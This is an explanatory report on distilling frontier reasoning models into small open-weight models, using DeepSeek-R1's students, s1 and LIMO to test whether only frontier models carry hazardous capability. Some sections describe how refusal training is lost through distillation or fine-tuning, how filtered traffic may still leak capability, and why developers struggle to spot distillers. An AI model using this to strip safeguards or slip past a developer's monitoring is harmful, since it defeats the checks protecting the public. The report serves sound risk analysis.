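# Distilling frontier reasoning into small open models as a route to hazardous capability

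## Distillation, small open models and the view that only the newest large model is dangerous

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and the student small. Most distillation is routine, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own flagship models. But it also lets people with modest hardware give a small model some of the abilities of a far more expensive one. This is relevant to a common assumption in AI policy that only the newest and largest models can help anyone do serious harm. If this frontier-only view is right, governments and companies need to guard a handful of systems and can worry much less about the rest.

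### Parameters, open weights and reasoning traces

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the parameters until these probabilities fit a set of example texts. The main round of training is very expensive. Fine-tuning, a further round on a smaller, selected set of data, costs far less and can still change the model's behaviour considerably.

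An open-weight model is a model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and retrain. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer this term to "open-source" because many developers who publish the weights keep back the training data and the full code. Users of a closed model never hold the weights. They send text to the company's servers, usually through a programming interface (an API), and receive text in return.

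A small model here means one with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, so that it can run on one or a few graphics cards. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, so a small model today may well outperform a frontier model from some years ago.

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Claude models restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop lines of reasoning that fail. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* puts the length of a trace at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Traces are valuable for distillation because they record how the teacher model reached an answer as well as the answer itself.

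### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces distillation to 2006, when Bucilua and colleagues used teacher models to generate synthetic data and trained small classifiers on it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They started from the observation that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the chance it gives to a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the classifier generalises.

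*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture that a human labels "cat". A teacher model might assign 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit, from which the student model can learn that this particular cat looks rather like a fox. Training pushes the student's whole list of probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree. It is the sum over all options k of p(k) log [p(k)/q(k)], where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's.

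Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Distillation therefore removed 72 of the 79 extra errors, or about 91% of the gap. This somewhat overstates how well distillation makes up for size, because part of the gap came from the training recipe. The large network was trained with techniques against overfitting and with shifted copies of the images, none of which the small one received directly. Still, the distilled network gained the benefit of the shifted images without seeing any.

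In a second experiment in the same paper, Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a single setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits, including 2s that looked a little like 3s.

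### Training on the teacher's text

That channel requires access to the teacher's probabilities. The alternative, training on what the teacher writes, dates back to work on machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted a student to match its teacher's probabilities over whole sentences. Doing this exactly is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible sentence. So they had the teacher translate the training set, kept the highest-scoring translation a search could find for each sentence, and trained the student on those translations as if they were the correct ones.

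Kim and Rush admitted that this looked like a poor approximation. In one of their tests, between German and English, the single translation from a simple search accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability on average. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. After they deleted its least important parameters, it had 13 times fewer than the teacher, with a loss of 0.4 points on BLEU, a standard translation score.

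Distillation from today's chat models mostly uses the same loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Write x for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p for the student's probability:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position, the student receives the prompt and the teacher's answer so far, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, describes the total loss as a sum over the answer's tokens only.

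Suppose the prompt asks for twelve times twelve and the teacher's answer has three tokens, "It", "is" and "144". The numbers below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Teacher's token | Student's p before training | −log p | Student's p after training | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 144 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
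| Loss | | 2.30 | | 0.38 |

A loss of 2.30 means the student had a one-in-ten chance of writing the teacher's full answer (0.50 × 0.80 × 0.25). Training raises this to about two in three. Most of the initial loss comes from "144", the token the student gave the lowest probability, and the training signal is strongest there.

The text shows only the teacher's answer, 144, and omits the probabilities it assigned to other answers, which might show 124 as a distant second choice. Less of this information is missing as the amount of text grows. Kim and Rush point out that if one samples answers from the teacher at random, the average of this simple loss equals the exact whole-sentence loss, which they could not compute. A large enough sample of text therefore carries much of the information in the hidden probabilities, which is one reason the number of answers a distiller can collect matters so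 much.

Distilling reasoning traces requires no new training method. The student trains on the teacher's trace followed by its final answer, sometimes weighting the two differently. Fang and colleagues explain that traces help smaller models by breaking one hard jump from question to answer into steps that are easier to learn. They also warn that traces may be noisy, wordy or specific to the teacher, so a student that copies them exactly may learn the teacher's style more than its reasoning. Another problem they list is that the student always continues the teacher's text during training but must continue its own in use. An early mistake can then lead to a situation that no training example covered, and a long trace gives the student many chances to make one.

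### Why closed models usually allow only the text

To match a teacher's probabilities, the trainer needs the full list of them at every position, and the standard methods also need the two models to share a vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on distilling web-browsing agents, notes. Someone who runs an open-weight teacher can compute the list, but a customer of a closed model usually gets only text. OpenAI's API is a partial exception. Its reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes an option to return log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and warns that support for the API's options can differ for newer reasoning models. Those 20 tokens are a small fraction of a vocabulary of many thousands.

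OpenAI and Anthropic also withhold their models' raw reasoning traces and provide summaries instead. Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw text, and a different model writes the summaries. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* gives illicit distillation as the reason its API encrypts the reasoning, and adds that models trained this way can inherit capabilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. With an open-weight reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, whoever runs the model can read every token it writes, including its reasoning.

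### Capability and willingness

Anthropic's worry depends on the difference between a model's capability (what it can do) and its willingness (what it will do on request). A hazardous capability is the ability to give material help with serious harm, such as chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such help, but this training mainly changes willingness, and the model may keep the underlying knowledge. Refusal is a learned behaviour stored in the model's weights, so people who have the weights can train it out, as Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

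For a closed model, both the refusal rate and the underlying capability matter, because the company controls the only copy and can keep the refusals in place. A high refusal rate is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because it describes the model as released, and users can later remove the refusals. It is more useful to measure how well the model performs without them. It may perform badly, since removing refusals adds no knowledge and a compliant model can still give wrong answers in a confident tone.

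Distillation can by itself separate a model's capabilities from its safety measures. A student model trained on a teacher's solutions to programming problems learns programming, but those solutions may not show it when to decline a request. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published the brief *Adversarial Distillation* in February 2026. Its main concern is that unauthorised distillers can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

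### Three claims inside the frontier-only view

People who hold the frontier-only view seldom spell it out, and it combines three claims that could fail separately.

1. Dangerous ability exists only in the largest models.
2. Smaller models will stay below the danger line, meaning the level of ability at which a model's help with serious harm becomes material.
3. Guarding the frontier model guards the ability.

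The best reason to tie danger to size is that size has been a decent guide to capability. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some that were about 400 times larger than others. They call size an imperfect but usable proxy for capability or risk, because substantially larger advanced models are often more capable. Laws that select models by the computing power used to train them rely on similar reasoning. The proxy should work best among models that learned in similar ways. It fits a distilled student less well because some of the student's ability comes from computation used to train the teacher, and neither the student's parameter count nor its own training computation reflects that.

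The best support for the prediction that small models will remain too weak to be dangerous is that a small network has limited capacity. According to Fang and colleagues, direct transfer often fails when the gap in capacity between teacher and student is too large. In an early experiment, Hinton and colleagues cut their digit-reading student to 30 units per layer, which left it much too small to capture all of the teacher's knowledge. It did best at settings that put less weight on the options to which the teacher gave the lowest probabilities, and they concluded that ignoring this part of the teacher's signal can help so small a student. One way to ease the limit is to distil through a chain of intermediate models, each a little smaller than the last, although mistakes can pass down the chain.

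A student may not need to store everything its teacher does, either. Fang and colleagues describe a student with 8 million parameters that predicts where in a cell a protein is found. Its accuracy was 0.75, against 0.81 and 0.80 for two teachers that were 81 and 150 times larger. This is one narrow task, though, and it is far from clear that hazardous work divides into tasks so narrow. There is also a more general problem with the view that only the newest large model is dangerous. The level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, whatever it is, stays roughly fixed while the frontier advances, so a student that always trails its teacher by the same distance will reach that level some time after the teacher does. A limit on small models' capacity supports the view only if it keeps them below that level, and showing that they trail the frontier does not establish this.

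The case for guarding the frontier model is the most practical of the three. Zhang lists what the developer of a closed model can do after release: update the safety filters, monitor use, revoke access, or shut the system down. None of this is possible with published weights. The Frontier Model Forum holds that a student's capabilities depend in part on how many outputs the distiller obtains from the teacher and on the computing power available for training. Every term in the loss function requires a token that the teacher generated, so a company that cuts off access to those outputs also cuts off the training signal.

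That argument holds only if several things are true. The company must be able to tell distillers from customers, which the Forum calls a significant technical challenge because ordinary users make the same kinds of request. There must be no open-weight teacher of similar ability. Students must also acquire the ability from outputs that the company would think to withhold. A filter that blocks dangerous answers lets through mathematics, programming and ordinary science, and how much hazardous capability a student can build from those is an empirical question. The digit experiment, in which the student learned to read 3s from a training set without any, is a reason not to assume that the answer is none. However, that student had the teacher's full probabilities, while a student of a closed model usually has only the text.

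## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, trained on text that R1 had generated during its development. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, a note from the Alan Turing Institute, point out that the licence lets anyone use the models freely and build on them. Within weeks someone was running one of the smaller models on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card, at only 1.2 tokens per second.

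The release is a useful test of the claim that only the largest models are highly capable, because DeepSeek described its training method and published scores for the teacher and all six students.

### How the teacher learned, and what the students received

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a teacher trained largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. For each question the model wrote a group of answers. Simple rules then scored them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running a program against test cases. What the model learned from an answer depended on how that answer did relative to the rest of its group:

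$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of answers in the group, rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, so the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

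DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, its large general model. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The reasoning traces grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, though the reinforcement learning included no examples of this. But the traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable traces and then ran reinforcement learning again.

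The students' training data came from this second run. DeepSeek had the partly trained model answer each question several times, kept only correct answers, and threw out traces that mixed languages or were otherwise unreadable. This left about 600,000 samples of reasoning. The company added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, drawn mainly from the process it had used for an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3. It first used the full set of 800,000 to make the teacher, retraining V3-Base on it and then finishing R1 with another round of reinforcement learning. Creating the samples took about 5,000 hours of graphics-card time. DeepSeek puts the cost at $10,000, out of $294,000 for the whole R1 project. The $294,000 excludes the training of V3, which Mercer and colleagues put at roughly $5.6 million.

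The average sample is 5,355 tokens long, so the full set has about 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics makes up 49% of the samples, programming 26%, and science just over 1%.

DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, using two or three passes over the data. It did not train these models with reinforcement learning, although it found that adding some brought significant further gains. The published scores therefore underestimate what these models could do with more training.

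### The scores by size and subject

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on a single try, averaged over repeated tries. AIME 2024 is the competition mentioned above. MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, from school level to competition level. GPQA Diamond has very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and LiveCodeBench has recent problems from programming contests. GPT-4o was OpenAI's general chat model (the table uses the May 2024 version), and o1-mini was the smaller of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

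| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| o1-mini | undisclosed | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| R1 (teacher) | 671 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student | 8 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
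| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student | 70 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but clearly lost on the science and programming tests. The 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on all of these except the science test, GPQA Diamond, where it was 0.8 points behind, so the claim in *DeepSeek-R1* that it outperformed GPT-4o "across the board" is slightly wrong. The 32- and 70-billion-parameter models beat o1-mini on all four tests, but had lower ratings on Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

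AIME scores rose most with size among the smallest students. The score nearly doubled between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students, but rose by only 2.9 points between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students. Size may not explain all of the difference, because the starting models differed in other ways too. For example, the two smallest students began as versions of Qwen that already specialised in mathematics.

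The gap between student and teacher also varied by subject. The 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 86% of its teacher's score on MATH-500, but 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. It scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The 70-billion Llama was the best student on GPQA Diamond but did worse than the 32-billion Qwen on AIME. One plausible explanation is that a small network can learn a way of working through problems more easily than it can store the facts that science questions require.

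These comparisons with other models do not show how much each student gained, because DeepSeek did not publish the students' pre-distillation scores. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, whose results Mercer and colleagues report, tested the model that the 7-billion-parameter student started from. It scored 16.7% on AIME and 52.4% on a test of MATH problems. If DeepSeek and the Hong Kong researchers tested in similar ways, distillation closed about 61% of the gap between the starting model and R1 on AIME and about 90% on MATH.

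Repeated attempts raise the scores further. When DeepSeek ran each model 64 times per AIME question and took the most common answer, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 80.0%, the same as o1-mini under the same procedure. The 70-billion-parameter student scored 86.7%, which equals R1's result by majority vote. Running a small model many times takes little compute, so majority voting helps its users a good deal, but only on problems with answers short enough to tally.

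### Could the student have learned this alone?

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach these scores through reinforcement learning without a teacher. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. With 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, the model made over five million attempts. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled model. The distilled model also led on LiveCodeBench (57.2% to 40.2%), GPQA Diamond (62.1% to 55.0%) and MATH-500 (94.3% to 91.6%).

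The two training signals help explain the difference. In this form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several thousand tokens and gets little feedback beyond whether the answer was right. In distillation, the student is trained to predict every token of a correct solution, including solutions to problems it would never have solved by itself.

If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning should do worst on weak models, and the evidence at smaller sizes partly supports it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But the same paper also describes a run on an older 7-billion Qwen mathematics model that reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. With only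 8,000 training problems, the Hong Kong team raised its 7-billion model's score from 16.7% to 33.3%. So reinforcement learning can work on a model of that size, but the model that DeepSeek trained by distillation from the same starting point scored 55.5%.

DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model gives excellent results, while small models that rely on large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still do worse. It also concluded that going beyond the current limits of machine intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

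The comparison at 32 billion parameters supports the first conclusion for anyone who already has a teacher model, but it covers only one size and one recipe, and it excludes the computation used to train R1. Someone who downloads R1 or its students doesn't have to repeat that computation, so the comparison is fair for them, but it would be misleading as an account of where the students' ability came from. Reinforcement learning also improved the distilled students further, so the two methods can be combined.

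### Leaked questions, narrow subjects and the need for a teacher

A model can score highly because it saw the test questions in training. To limit this, DeepSeek took its mathematics problems for the later training stages from competitions held before 2023, and it deleted texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts from the data for V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* concedes that the filter cannot catch paraphrases and that tests published before 2024 may have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek also could not filter the data that Alibaba and Meta had used for the main round of training on the student models. AIME 2024 took place several months before the Qwen2.5 models came out, so its problems could have been in their training data.

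AIME 2025 offers a partial check for leakage because it took place in February 2025, after the students' release. *First-step Evaluation Report*, a set of test runs posted in a code repository, gives the 32-billion-parameter student a score of 57.7% and also lists a 63% result from the testing company Artificial Analysis. These scores are 10 to 15 points below the student's score on the 2024 exam. R1 fell by about 5 points and OpenAI's o1 did not fall, so a harder exam is probably not the whole explanation. Leakage may have inflated the student's 2024 score, or the student may cope less well with unfamiliar problems. However, each year's exam has only about 30 questions, so the student's drop amounts to three or four questions. Most of the ability looks real, since the student still scored far above GPT-4o, which averaged 2 out of 15 on the 2025 problems, or about 13%. The LiveCodeBench results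 also support this, because DeepSeek used problems published from August 2024 onwards, which leaves less room for leakage, and the 32-billion-parameter student still reached 87% of its teacher's score.

The narrow range of subjects is a more serious limit. Three-quarters of the samples are mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and discard the bad ones. Mercer and colleagues note that such subjects are easier to automate, and ask whether simple reinforcement learning works only where answers are clearly right or wrong. Much hazardous work is harder to check. A wrong step in a laboratory may show up only after weeks, and its cause may be unclear even then.

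Skill at reasoning also doesn't guarantee broad knowledge. o1-mini was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics, but it scored 7.0% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while GPT-4o scored 38.2%. DeepSeek published no SimpleQA scores for its students. *First-step Evaluation Report* gives the 32-billion-parameter student a score of about 5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many disciplines. The original R1 scored 8.5%, so the student's low score partly reflects the limits of its teacher.

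The students also depended on a strong teacher. None of them beat R1 on a single try at any of the four tests in the table, and without R1's reinforcement learning there would have been no 600,000 correct traces to copy. To that extent the release supports the frontier-only view, because the ability appeared first in a very large model. But only one company had to do the expensive part, and only once. After DeepSeek published the weights, no one could cut off access to R1, and anyone with the hardware could use it to generate new training data. They might need far fewer than 800,000 samples, since other teams soon reported large gains from about a thousand.

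Newer small models have surpassed all these scores. In May 2025 DeepSeek used an updated R1 to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which scored 76.3% on AIME 2025. That is well above the score of the January student with four times as many parameters. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B has since reached 85.7%.

### Do the students refuse less?

Test scores measure a student's capability, not its willingness to help with a harmful request. There was reason to expect the students to refuse such requests somewhat less often, because they were trained on reasoning samples from a version of R1 that had not yet gone through its last round of reinforcement learning, which included harmlessness training. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own to make up for this.

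The loss of refusals is harder to measure than it seems. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with the "instruct" versions of Qwen and Llama, which their makers had trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The paper describes these as the students' starting models, but DeepSeek's list of starting models includes only one instruct model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other five students started from versions without that final training, so they may have had few refusals to lose. Only the 70-billion-parameter pair compares the same model before and after distillation.

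Two teams tested that pair. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, used English prompts and had GPT-4o judge whether each response was safe. Zhang and colleagues, at the telecoms company China Unicom, used questions in Chinese about discrimination and violations of social values.

| Test (all figures in %) | Llama 3.3 70B | 70-billion student |
|---|---|---|
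| English: safe responses, company and government safety rules | 52.9 | 46.0 |
| English: safe responses, requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 |
| English: safe responses, misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 |
| English: safe responses, phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Chinese: risky questions refused | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Chinese: harmful answers | 6.9 | 3.5 |

The student did worse on every English test and better on both Chinese measures. The tests' subject matter seems to explain part of this difference. Even in English, Zhou and colleagues found the student 11 points safer than Llama on hateful and toxic content, but more than 20 points less safe on security risks. The security results matter more for hazardous capability, and one of those tests shows the largest drop in the table. But Llama 3.3 was a weak starting point, since it already complied in nearly all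 the phishing conversations, while OpenAI's o3-mini stayed safe in 95% of them.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the two models' answers to questions that both had answered unsafely. Two automatic graders rated the student's answers as more helpful to the person asking. In the phishing test, another grader scored the student 1.96 out of 5 for skill at manipulation, against 1.61 for Llama. So on these tests the student was somewhat more likely to comply and somewhat more capable. However, the graders were language models, and a high helpfulness rating does not establish that the advice would work.

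The Chinese results are mixed. On average, the six students refused 1.3 points less often than the instruct models, and the share of responses that handled the question responsibly, with some positive guidance, was 4.9 points lower. The share of harmful answers was also 2.4 points lower, mostly because of the smallest model. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter students gave a few harmful answers, while the corresponding instruct models gave none.

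A later experiment avoids the problem of mismatched starting models. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already had safety training, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and distilled larger models from the same families into them using about 15,000 harmless instructions. When the training text had the usual chat format, all three students complied with harmful requests more often on all four safety tests. The increases varied widely. On one test, compliance rose from 16% to 51% for the Gemma student but by only 4 points for the Llama student.

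Two results cast doubt on whether distillation itself was responsible. With the same data in plain text, without the markers that structure a chat, most of the increases were small or absent. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the students on the harmless data without a teacher, the Gemma student's compliance on that test rose to 53%, slightly higher than with a teacher. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training in general, which can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. These students did not learn from reasoning traces, so the experiment explains only part of what may have happened to DeepSeek's distilled models.

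The loss is reversible. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its students on about 50,000 samples that mixed safety training with reasoning, and refusals rose by about 18 points without a significant decline in reasoning. But the original weights remain available, so a safer version protects only those who choose to use it. DeepSeek's hosted service also has a separate filter that reviews conversations. In the company's tests with prompts written to defeat R1's safety training, the model gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. Someone who runs a downloaded student has no such filter unless they install one.

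## s1, LIMO and what small students fail to learn

DeepSeek trained its student models on 800,000 samples. Within weeks of their release, two research teams reported large gains in competition mathematics after fine-tuning Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only about a thousand. Their results suggest that much of the ability a student shows after fine-tuning may have been present beforehand, in which case guarding the teacher model achieves less than it seems to.

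### Two training sets of about a thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, most of them mathematical. They used the API of Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, to collect a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. They removed failed and badly formatted items, then every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496. They filled most of the final set of 1,000 by repeatedly picking a field at random and drawing a question from it, favouring long traces as a sign of difficulty. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the solutions in this set correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

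Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 graphics cards, or about 7 card-hours, which would cost roughly $20 at an assumed rental price of $3 per card-hour. That excludes the cost of the 59,000 Gemini traces, the filtering and any failed attempts, but anyone who downloads the published set of 1,000 avoids those costs.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose the 817 problems in *LIMO* from a pool of tens of millions. They dropped problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept those that stronger models, including R1, often failed. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts, R1, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they were training. The team selected correct solutions with a clear structure and frequent checking. So LIMO is only partly a case of distillation from a stronger model. It trained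 the same student as s1 on slightly fewer examples, so its training run was probably cheap too.

The table gives both teams' results as percentages. OpenThoughts is a public set of R1 traces on mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, and NuminaMath is a public set of step-by-step mathematics solutions.

| Tested by | Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
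| Muennighoff and colleagues | none (starting model) | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | s1 selection | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | random selection | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | whole pool | 59,029 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| Ye and colleagues | none (starting model) | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
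| Ye and colleagues | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| Ye and colleagues | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |

Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, so s1's examples closed about 70% of the gap between student and teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues then lengthened the student's reasoning. When the student was about to end its trace, they blocked the ending and added the word "Wait", which often led it to correct a mistake. This raised the student's score to 56.7%.

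The AIME figures are rough. The two teams' scores for the same starting model differ by ten points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reran nine smaller reasoning models with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest swings on small tests such as AIME.

On the 2025 exam, which the starting model cannot have seen, LIMO scored 44.6% and s1 only 26.7%, or 36.7% with forced extra thinking. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions. The resulting model, s1.1, scored 50.0%, answering seven more of the 30 questions correctly than s1 had without forced thinking. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 traces, at 49.6%, although other testers have measured 58% to 63%. By either figure, s1.1 came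 surprisingly close with 1,000 traces.

### How much the selection mattered

Both teams credit careful selection of training examples, but their evidence for it is mixed. In the s1 tests, the model trained on the selected set answered four more AIME 2024 questions correctly than one trained on a random set, but scored only 2.4 points higher on MATH-500. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours and yielded one more correct AIME answer than training on the selected thousand examples.

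LIMO beat both larger sets on all ten tests, but those sets differed from it in more than size. Training on NuminaMath made the student worse, probably because of the solutions themselves. Ye and colleagues also trained on good and poor solutions to the same 500 problems, and the student trained on the good ones scored about 15 points higher on AIME. Training on 500 randomly chosen problems from past AIME exams, with solutions by R1, reached 51.5%, not far below LIMO.

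Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, examined the claim more closely. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on traces that varied in number, length, subject and teacher, and sorted the AIME 2024 problems into four levels of difficulty. On medium problems, the starting model scored about 10%. Fine-tuning on more than about 500 randomly chosen R1 traces raised the score to around 90%, provided the traces weren't unusually short. Gemini's traces worked less well. Choosing training problems that resembled the exam's changed the score by only about one point.

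On hard problems, however, models trained on about a thousand traces scored roughly 25%. Each doubling of the number of examples then added about the same amount to accuracy, until it levelled off near 65%. All the models struggled with the hardest problems, which call for an unusual idea. So the claim that a thousand examples are enough holds for problems of middling difficulty. A developer can do without expert curation, but still needs a good teacher model, and far more of its generated text for hard problems.

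### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

These gains have two possible explanations. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the main round of training on trillions of tokens, had already given the model the ability to reason, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues largely agree, provided the model has the relevant knowledge and room to think at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the s1 work again, still describes the ability as latent in the pretrained weights. The other explanation is that traces teach the student something it could not do before.

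The frontier-only view depends heavily on what fine-tuning does. If it draws out abilities the base model (the model as pretraining leaves it) already has, the danger lies as much in the base model as in the teacher. A company could guard its frontier model perfectly and still not prevent the result, because a thousand traces could come from another teacher or partly from human experts. A thousand requests would also be hard to notice among ordinary customers' traffic. If traces teach new abilities, and many are needed, cutting off access to the teacher is much more useful.

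The best evidence that fine-tuning draws out ability a model already has comes from a comparison in *LIMO*. Ye and colleagues trained two Qwen models with the same architecture and number of parameters on the same 817 examples. Qwen2.5, whose pretraining had included better mathematics and programming data, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500. The older Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% and 60.4%. Qwen1.5's scores before training would strengthen the comparison by showing how much it gained, but the examples clearly could not make up for its weaker pretraining.

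The results of Sun and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training on traces from a single branch of mathematics worked about as well on medium-difficulty problems as training on a mixture, so the examples can hardly have supplied the particular mathematics each problem needed. The many wrong answers in s1's training set are also consistent with this, since a student model can learn a way of working from a solution that reaches a wrong answer.

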